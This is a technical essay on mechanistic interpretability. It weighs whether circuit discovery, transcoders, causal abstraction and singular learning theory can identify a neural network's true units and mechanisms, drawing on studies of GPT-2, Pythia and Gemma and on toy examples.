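The counting proof uses a coarse graph with one edge for each head and MLP layer, which gives 156 edges in GPT-2 small. If each score can take 100 rounded values, the proof guarantees a match only for up to 22 scores, or 11 prompts with two names each. The finer graph in the experiments has far more subsets of edges, so near-matches are more plausible there. The proof is a good reason to look for several subnetworks, but the evidence that GPT-2 has them comes from the experiments.

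### Circuits for rare and common words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits with different edges perform different computations. Their task required copying from earlier in the prompt, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict "D". They drew the words from four bands by frequency in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

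The models appear at first to use different circuits for rare and common words. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped by 38.5% on average, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. This difference is small but statistically reliable. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words also had more edges.

Each band's circuit nevertheless worked well on the other bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions, added edges from one band's circuit, and tested the result on every band. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the edges came from.

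They describe the added edges as unique to one band, but this doesn't fit their other results. Adding these edges closed the whole gap between the common edges and the complete circuit, while edges found in only one condition contributed almost nothing in a separate analysis. They seem to have added all of a circuit's edges outside the common set, so the test is good evidence that whole circuits transfer between bands, but weaker evidence about the edges unique to each band.

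Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit also hides much of what the circuits share. In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions kept only 13.7% of the full circuits' accuracy. Edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The smallest model performed the task too poorly for a reliable estimate.

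Repeated searches on the same word-frequency band found circuits that differed almost as much as those from different bands. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three runs, but a circuit from one run worked about equally well on another run's data. Much of the difference between circuits therefore comes from the search and the sample of prompts, not from word frequency.

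Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped activations at the final token between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as with swaps inside a band. The models' predictions did settle later for rare words (about 78% to 90% of the way through the layers) than for common ones (about 61% to 72%), so the same circuit can take more layers to settle on some inputs than on others.

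To check that their method could detect different mechanisms, they trained small transformers to follow two rules. The models learned to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorized table after another. Ablation confirmed in six models that copying depended on attention heads and that answering from the table depended on MLP layers. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 78.9%, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 21.1% and did not transfer.

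This control makes the copying result more convincing, but the two rules used very different parts of the model, so the method might still miss two mechanisms that share most of their components. It also keeps or removes an edge at every token position at once, so it can't detect circuits that use the same edge at different positions. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement found similarly broad transfer, at 94% to 99%.

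### Counting edges or whole components

A circuit's score can depend heavily on which edges the researcher keeps during the test. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge, so it can include many edges that are not in the circuit diagram.

Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the edges common to all five conditions at both edge level and source level. Accuracy was between 12% and 62% at edge level, and between 51% and 99% at source level. The difference ranged from 22 points in the smallest model to 85 points in the largest. Source-level evaluation can therefore make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect. It can also make two circuits look the same when they connect the same components differently.

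Shared components are weak evidence of a shared mechanism because many components are useful for almost every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured this on six tasks in five models. For each example, the researchers selected the 10% of units with the highest estimated importance, then defined the task's circuit as the units selected for at least half of its examples. The table gives results for one of their two methods for estimating importance.

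| Measurement | Heads and MLP layers | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples, but ablating the circuit for one task damaged the other tasks about as much as that task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but the selected neurons changed from one example to the next. Preliminary tests with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B gave results similar to those for neurons.

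The choice of method can also change a circuit more than the choice of task does. When the two methods estimated importance for the same task, their component circuits overlapped by only 23% on average, while the circuits that one of these methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Researchers therefore can't infer that two tasks use different mechanisms just because their published circuits overlap little.

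### One mechanism or many

Chen and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that a language model performs a task through many competing mechanisms, none of which is the correct one. Bayat Makou and colleagues instead suggest that the search samples from an equivalence class of subnetworks that perform the same computation. They leave open whether the model also contains several independent pathways.

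A larger version of the parallel French wiring shows how one computation can produce many circuits. Suppose ten neurons each write a tenth of the French signal, and a later layer needs at least half of the total. Any five neurons are enough, so there are 252 smallest circuits, and some pairs of these circuits share no neurons. All ten neurons do the same thing on every French text, and the later layer reads only their sum, so finding two circuits with no shared neurons would not show that the network has two separate mechanisms.

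Chen and colleagues' ablations are hard to reconcile with independent mechanisms for the names task. Removing subnetwork A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy falls to 46.2%. If B worked independently inside the full model, it should still have given the right answer. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the remaining edges interfere with B. Training may have made this failure more likely, because it rewarded subnetworks whose removal damages the model.

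Noise also causes some of the disagreement between circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that an edge's importance varies between inputs even when it is measured exactly, and a fixed cut-off can turn small variations into different circuits. Better methods can reduce this problem. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a search whose circuits were at least as stable as those of a standard method when the data was resampled. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 97.3% between runs in image classifiers, using a method that keeps only the components it selects reliably. But a stable circuit may not be the only one, because a search that always breaks ties the same way will return the same circuit every time.

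Some circuits may differ because they use different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task, such as the names task with three people instead of two. Circuits for one variant often failed on another, and in some pairs neither circuit worked on the other's prompts. One task label can therefore cover several mechanisms. Testing A and B on unfamiliar prompts would help to show whether their mechanisms differ, because circuits that perform the same computation should usually make the same mistakes.

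Removing edges from the full model would be a more direct test. Researchers could leave the 96 shared edges in place and remove the rest of A, then restore those edges and remove the rest of B. If the model still works in both cases but fails when they remove both sets, it has some redundancy. They could then remove half of A's unshared edges and half of B's. If A and B are independent mechanisms, this would probably break both, so it should do more damage than removing all of A's unshared edges. If the edges instead belong to one redundant pool, like the ten French neurons, removing a mixture should do about as much damage as removing the same number from A alone.

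## Whether the network itself favours one choice of units

A transformer's weights determine which layer a neuron is in, what it reads and what it writes. The order of the neurons is arbitrary, and so is their scale with some nonlinearities. Researchers disagree about whether the weights also determine which neurons belong to the same mechanism. In the parallel wiring of the French case, for example, the weights leave open whether the three neurons are one unit or three.

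Work on decomposition usually assumes that the network itself favours one choice of units. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the weights of a small language model, and they call parameter components that meet all their conditions strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms. They add in a footnote that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. They also assume that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, because otherwise it would have no separable parts to find.

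### Neurons and the nonlinearity

The simplest reason to prefer neurons as units is that the nonlinearity in an MLP layer acts on each neuron separately. The rest of the layer is linear, so any choice of coordinates can describe it equally well. If the neuron axes matter to the mechanisms, a method that can learn any direction should often learn directions that align with individual neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that some transcoder features are copies of single neurons, and they call these neuron features. They are evidence that the network itself favours one choice of units in later layers. A neuron in a gated MLP has two reading vectors, and its activation can be positive or negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign, whose reading directions are the sum and the difference of the two vectors.

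In late layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, neuron features accounted for 57.9% to 82.8% of all feature activations. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The neuron features alone gave the same similarity, while all the other features together gave about 0.05.

Ablation supports this in at least one case. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one MLP layer. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of the matching transcoder features, the model's accuracy at addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%.

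The usual objection to treating neurons as the units is that they are polysemantic. The same study found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones are not. For specific word pairs, the chosen transcoder feature was most active on its pair in 75.6% of cases, while the chosen neuron almost never was. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it uses three polysemantic neurons, while the transcoder has cleaner "red" features that each combine two to four neurons. So the steps of the computation may happen in neurons even where combinations of neurons are easier to understand.

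A transcoder's features depend on where training starts. In one type of transcoder, the features that did not match neurons stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, while those that matched neurons moved to directions unrelated to their starting ones. This suggests that the data determine the features that match neurons and leave many of the others partly arbitrary.

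When the transcoders' encoders started at neuron directions, 92% of the features had an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron after training, compared with 11% from a random start. Training also reached the same loss sooner. If both starting points lead to the same loss, the loss does not favour neurons for most of these features. The Jacobian is stronger evidence for neurons because the transcoders were not trained to match it.

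Even if neurons are the right units within a layer, this does not show how to group them across layers. In the French case, taking neurons as the units gives three neurons under either wiring. Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined two cross-layer transcoders and found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron (the correlations were between −0.59 and −0.93). They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, but cross-layer superposition could produce the same pattern. In the scattered AND network, each answer comes from about ten neurons that also serve thousands of other answers, so even a perfectly faithful cross-layer feature would not closely match any one of them.

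### What interventions settle

Neurons also run in a fixed order, and a researcher can change the activation of any of them. The theory of causal abstraction uses these interventions to decide whether a simple diagram correctly describes a complicated system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as

$$\tau\big(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \text{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

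Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the diagram and $i$ is an intervention on the network. $\text{Run}$ gives the values of all the variables, $\tau$ translates the network's values into the diagram's, and $\omega$ translates the intervention. The condition requires that intervening on the network and then translating its values gives the same result as translating the intervention and then running the diagram. In a constructive abstraction, each variable in the diagram also has its own set of neurons, and these sets do not overlap.

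This condition can rule out some diagrams of a multi-step circuit. In the three-input AND, setting the intermediate result $y$ to zero before the second layer reads it makes the answer $z$ zero. A diagram with an arrow from $y$ to $z$ predicts this, but one in which $z$ depends directly on $a$, $b$ and $c$, with $y$ as a side branch, wrongly predicts that $z$ will not change.

A diagram that omits $y$ is harder to fault because it makes no prediction about interventions on $y$. Geiger and colleagues give an example of a correct diagram that omits an entire layer. Their network has four inputs and two hidden layers of four neurons each, and it checks whether the first two inputs match if and only if the last two do. Each pair of neurons in the first hidden layer corresponds to one variable in the diagram, and no variable corresponds to the second hidden layer.

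Interventions also show which layer contains a neuron that could have been in another. The AND neuron in the earlier example can be in layer 1 or layer 3 without changing the output. Setting $y$ to zero after layer 2 removes the AND if the neuron is in layer 1 and has no effect if it is in layer 3. But a diagram that specifies only that the output contains the AND of $a$ and $b$ is correct for both networks. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that, in general, exact agreement under interventions does not establish where the network represents each of the diagram's variables. A constructive abstraction adds this information by assigning each variable to particular parts of the network.

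Those assignments still allow different groupings. One diagram of the French case has a single variable, $F$, for the total that the three neurons write along $v$, and its permitted interventions set all three neurons at once. It is exact for both the parallel wiring and the chain, because in both networks $F$ equals $a$ without intervention and later layers read only $F$. A second diagram, with three variables that each depend on the input, is exact only for the parallel wiring, because in the chain the later neurons depend on the first.

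Interventions can therefore rule out three parallel units in the chain, but in the parallel wiring both diagrams pass every test that applies to them. The three-variable diagram also predicts what happens when one neuron fails. If that made it better, the best diagram would always be the full list of neurons, and nobody would need larger units.

The choice of variables depends partly on which interventions count as simple. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that compares two pairs of bits and then compares the two results. One version stores both results. Another stores the first result and the final answer, which together determine the second result. The two versions translate into each other exactly, but setting the second result to "true" in one version means making the final answer copy the first result in the other, which is a more complicated operation. In a neural network, setting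 a single neuron is the obvious simple operation, so this is also a reason to choose neurons as the units.

### Matching a network to any algorithm

The condition for causal abstraction becomes almost empty if $\tau$ can be any function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that any algorithm can then match any network that meets five assumptions:

- there are countably many possible inputs, as is true of text;
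- no layer loses information about the input;
- in every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output;
- the algorithm's steps can fit the order of the layers;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the reason is that every input has its own hidden state, so the translation can label that state with whatever values the algorithm's variables would take on that input. A swap may produce a combination of labels that must give a particular output. The third assumption guarantees that some hidden state gives that output, and the translation can use that state.

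The translation must treat each layer separately, so it cannot move information between layers. This restriction does little to prevent errors about the algorithm's depth. If a network has enough layers for either a one-step or a two-step algorithm, the theorem implies that it can be matched to both.

The paper's experiments show how this can destroy evidence about location. In one task, a small three-layer network received four vectors and had to determine whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were. With linear translations, the match with an algorithm that checks each pair became much worse in the third layer, which suggests that the intermediate results are easier to find earlier. With nonlinear translations, the match was nearly perfect in every layer.

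On the task of choosing between two names, a nonlinear translation perfectly matched the algorithm to untrained Pythia models. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer translation network achieved a nearly perfect match at every checkpoint, so the translation must have been supplying much of the algorithm.

One reply is to test the translation on data that differ from its training data. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the match was poor. The check is useful, but the translations still worked on new sentences with familiar names, so the new data have to differ in the right way.

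Another reply is to allow only linear translations. Their success followed the model's progress at the task more closely. The restriction assumes that the model stores the relevant information linearly, and the researchers say they cannot justify their intuition that it does. *Parasite Features* (2026) adds that even linear translations can connect causally unrelated features so that together they imitate a variable in the algorithm. In one of its examples, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

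Philosophers faced a similar difficulty when they asked what it takes for a physical object to perform a computation. According to Geiger and colleagues, early answers required only some mapping from physical states to computational states, and "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this requirement was too weak. Geiger and colleagues recommend judging the permitted mappings by how well the resulting explanations generalize and predict.

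Stricter mappings would help rule out algorithms that a network does not run, but they would not distinguish between one French unit and three. The mapping for one unit adds three numbers and the mapping for three units leaves them unchanged, so any reasonable limit on complexity allows both.

### Weights that compute the same function

Some changes to a transformer's weights leave its function intact. Van Nierop compares them to gauge transformations in physics, which change the mathematical description of a system without changing the system. If the comparison is right, only the properties that equivalent weight settings share are facts about the network rather than about its description.

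The conclusion depends on what counts as equivalent. Van Nierop counts a change as an equivalence only if it follows a rule that someone could state without knowing the weights and apply before, during or after training. Changing the basis of an attention head meets this requirement, but moving a neuron to another layer does not, because the move works only if no other neuron interferes. Under this definition, a neuron's layer is therefore a real fact about the network.

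A broader definition would treat any two networks with the same outputs as equivalent, which is too broad for anyone who wants to know how a network works. Different methods can produce the same output, as Olah points out with the example of sorting algorithms. Under this definition, the layer of a movable neuron would be a matter of description, and so would the difference between the parallel and chain wirings.

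Networks that have the same outputs can respond differently to noise and further training. Suppose an error makes the first French neuron write 1% too much. The total rises by a third of a percent in the parallel wiring, because the other two neurons are unaffected, but by 1% in the chain, because both later neurons pass the error on.

Fine-tuning treats the two wirings differently for the same reason. If $w_1$ is the first neuron's writing weight and $T$ is the total, then

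$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial w_1} = a \;\text{ in the parallel wiring}, \qquad \frac{\partial T}{\partial w_1} = 3a \;\text{ in the chain}.$$

In the chain, the weight's gradient is three times as large, and each unit of change in the weight has three times the effect on the total. One step of gradient descent on this weight therefore changes the total nine times as much.

The position of a movable neuron matters in the same way. In the example with coordinates $(a,b,c,y)$, the neuron in layer 2 doubles $c$ by reading it and adding its value back. The network gives exactly the same outputs whether the AND neuron is in layer 1 or layer 3. But if a small error in the weights makes the AND neuron also write $\delta$ along $c$, the final value of $c$ changes by $2\delta$ when the neuron is in layer 1 and by $\delta$ when it is in layer 3.

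Some of the accepted symmetries can change how a network trains. Reordering the neurons does not affect training, but rescaling a neuron changes its gradients. Rotating the residual stream has no effect on plain gradient descent, but it can affect Adam, a widely used optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. So two networks can compute the same function and still respond differently to the same fine-tuning.

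These differences are a good reason to treat the layer and the wiring as real. They don't help an analyst choose how to group components into units, because the one-unit and three-unit diagrams describe the same weights. Noise and fine-tuning therefore have the same effect whichever diagram the analyst draws.

### Flat directions in the loss

Many weights in a trained network can change with little effect on its outputs. Singular learning theory measures this freedom, called degeneracy. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the region around a solution in which the loss is less than $\epsilon$ above its minimum. The local learning coefficient is

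$$\lambda = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\; \epsilon\, \frac{d}{d\epsilon} \log V(\epsilon).$$

In the simplest case, a network has $N$ weights, $N_{\text{free}}$ of them have no effect, and changing the others raises the loss quadratically. The coefficient is then $\lambda = \tfrac12(N - N_{\text{free}})$, half the number of weights that have an effect. The theory predicts that training tends towards solutions with a low coefficient.

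Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the free weights hide a network's structure and that a description unaffected by them should be easier to interpret. They replace the training loss with a measure of how far the outputs move from the original network's, and they keep $\epsilon$ above zero to allow for a small amount of noise. The effective parameter count is twice the resulting coefficient.

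"Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability" identifies three sources of freedom in a network's parameters: linearly dependent activations in a layer, linearly dependent gradients, and ReLU neurons that fire on exactly the same inputs. For the first and third, it shows how to choose new coordinates in which at least one connection disappears for every free direction. This suggests that the right coordinates make a network simpler, though the derivation covers fully connected ReLU networks and not transformers.

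The third source weakens the case for neurons as the natural units. Suppose two neurons in a layer are always both on or both off. If their inputs are 2 and 3, we can replace the first with their sum, 5, and have the next layer subtract the second from it to recover 2. Both neurons are still on or off together, so the outputs on the data stay the same. The nonlinearity fixes the pair's two-dimensional space but not the axes within it.

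Flatness is less useful for telling joint computation from a sequence of steps. Give each of the three French neurons one weight for reading $u$, one for reading $v$ and one for writing along $v$. On texts with positive $a$, as long as all three neurons stay active, the total is

$$T = a\, f(\text{the nine weights}),$$

where $f$ is a single number. Keeping the outputs the same requires only that $f$ stay equal to 1, so eight of the nine directions are free. The effective parameter count is 1 for the parallel wiring and 1 for the chain. Other features that use the same neurons could change these counts, but flatness alone does not separate the two arrangements.

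Effective parameter counts also depend on how much noise a researcher accepts. For a single weight $w$ with loss $c^2w^2 + w^4$ and $c = 0.1$, the second term dominates at loss levels well above 0.0001, and the count is one half. Well below that level, the first term dominates and the count is 1. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues don't prescribe a noise level. They suggest choosing one based on the research question, for example from how much networks trained from different seeds vary.

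Degeneracy might still help to group weights if we measure it on one part of the data at a time. Braun and colleagues relate their parameter components to directions in weight space that matter on some inputs but not on others. Earlier researchers measured this kind of degeneracy on subsets of the data that they chose in advance, whereas parameter decomposition finds the subsets itself. The three French neurons matter on the same texts and could form a group on that basis, but the group would be the same in both wirings.

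Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues also argue heuristically that modular networks are likely to be more degenerate. If training tends to find degenerate solutions, it should also tend to find modular networks, whose modules would be natural groups of neurons. This is perhaps the most promising reason to expect such groups, but a general tendency towards modularity isn't enough to locate the boundaries between modules.

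Training history could provide more specific evidence. In the parallel wiring, the writing weights of all three neurons have the same gradient, so neurons that start out alike grow together. In the chain, the second neuron has nothing to read until the first starts writing, so the gradient of its writing weight is zero at first. Saved checkpoints might show this delay, but the delay is evidence of a hand-off, which a researcher can test for directly in the finished network. Neurons that grow together might also belong to separate mechanisms that the same texts happen to train. And if two training runs ended with identical weights, the two networks would compute everything in the same way, even if their training histories differed.

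### Agreement between runs and models

If units belong to the network, different attempts to find them should give similar results. These attempts can be repeated decompositions of one network or decompositions of separately trained networks, and agreement supports a different conclusion in each case.

Decomposing one network repeatedly tests the method as well as the network. The 22,000 features that recurred in Shabalin and Piotrowski's largest transcoder are close in number to the layer's 20,480 neurons (counting each sign separately). Making the transcoder wider added few stable features, as we would expect if the neurons were the main thing in the layer for it to find.

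Stable features can also come from a shared bias. Two runs that start at neuron directions may agree because of that starting point, and two cross-layer transcoders might both skip the same step because skipping it lowers their penalty. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have different biases, so it would be informative if a parameter decomposition and a cross-layer transcoder grouped the same neurons across layers.

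Disagreement is also ambiguous. When separate runs of parameter decomposition disagree, for example, training may have missed the best decomposition, or many decompositions may be equally good. Better optimization should raise agreement in the first case but not in the second.

Separately trained networks cannot match neuron by neuron, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) therefore compares them through simplified causal models of their internal representations. It notes that even a given pair of detailed and simplified models can be aligned in more than one way. Whether two networks match can therefore depend on how much detail the comparison keeps. For example, a network with the AND neuron in layer 1 and another with it in layer 3 have the same algorithm if the comparison ignores layers, and different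 algorithms if it doesn't.

If a hundred networks trained from different seeds all computed some feature over three layers, that would be good evidence that training favours that arrangement. It would not show that the three layers form one unit, because we would still have to decide how to divide the computation into units in each network. We could also infer little from it about another network that happened to compute the feature in a single layer, whose mechanism would be unusual but just as real.

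### Prediction on new inputs

Researchers who doubt that a network has one true set of units can still ask which explanation makes better predictions. For example, a reader of Lange and colleagues' study of cross-layer transcoders cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than $+1$ and $-1$.

Lange and colleagues welcomed the test but did not accept that it fully captures faithfulness. Two models might multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their answers would match on every new pair of numbers, but a correct explanation of how one model multiplies would be false of the other.

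This example works only if the predictions concern outputs. Interrupting the models halfway would reveal different intermediate results, and damaging them would cause different errors. Researchers often want to predict these results and errors because they plan to edit or monitor a model. If new inputs and interventions both count as tests, the two sides disagree about much less.

Olah argues that two sorting algorithms forced to have the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same algorithm, and that transcoders can diverge only to a limited extent because each has to predict the real output of its layer. The French case is an exception. Its two wirings have identical activations and differ only in what the later neurons read, so checking activations at every layer is not enough by itself.

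Once an explanation gets all these predictions right, the remaining choice is between one unit and three. Olah distinguishes whether an explanation captures the true mechanism from whether it does so in the simplest way. He regards getting the mechanism wrong as more serious, because failing to find the simplest explanation mostly makes a network harder to understand. On this view, an analyst who draws three units for the parallel wiring when one would do has made the diagram longer but has not made a mistake about the network.

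### Realists, pragmatists and pluralists

Realists believe that a network has a correct division into parts and that a decomposition should find it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) collects several statements of this aim, including a search for "the true, disentangled features" and the ambition of carving networks at their joints. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes a related commitment in its definition of the field, which requires explanations to be falsifiable, causal and "ontic", meaning that they refer to real things in the network.

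If realists are right, methods such as parameter decompositions and transcoders should increasingly find the same units as their errors shrink, and units found for one purpose should work for others. The recurring neuron features provide some support for this within single layers. There is much less support across layers, where whether a feature appears once or several times still depends largely on the method.

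Pragmatists require an explanation to be useful for prediction or control, but do not expect it to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view as a possible response to their finding that small networks have many valid explanations. They cite a dispute about interventions that may activate pathways the network does not normally use. Critics said the resulting explanations misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders of the interventions replied in part that the explanations still let people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the two sides were judging the explanations by different goals.

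On the pragmatic view, the best units will vary with the task even when the methods work perfectly. Someone who wants to edit one layer's weights needs to know which neurons are in that layer, while someone summarizing how a model recognizes French may prefer a single cross-layer unit. The weakness of this view is that researchers cannot test an explanation on every future use. Two explanations may both predict a model's present behaviour, but only the one that describes the wiring correctly may predict the effect of an untried edit. A pragmatist therefore has reasons to care about mechanisms too, especially where safety depends on how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations.

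Pluralists accept several descriptions at once because mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* compares this with the life sciences, where researchers study cells, organs, organisms and ecosystems without treating the smallest parts as the most real. It argues that no level is the only mechanistic one. A pluralist would expect good descriptions at different levels to fit together, so that each large unit breaks down into smaller ones whose combined behaviour matches its own.

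Pluralism suits the parallel wiring. The three neurons are parts of one French mechanism, just as cells are parts of an organ, so an analyst can use either diagram. But pluralism doesn't remove every conflict. Méloux and colleagues kept the goal and the level of detail fixed and still found explanations that placed the same step on different neurons. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

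The comparison applies to the choice between one unit and three units in the parallel wiring, but not to the choice between the parallel and chain diagrams. Those two diagrams have the same level of detail but imply different effects when the first neuron stops writing. At most one can be correct for a given network, and a single ablation can show which is wrong.
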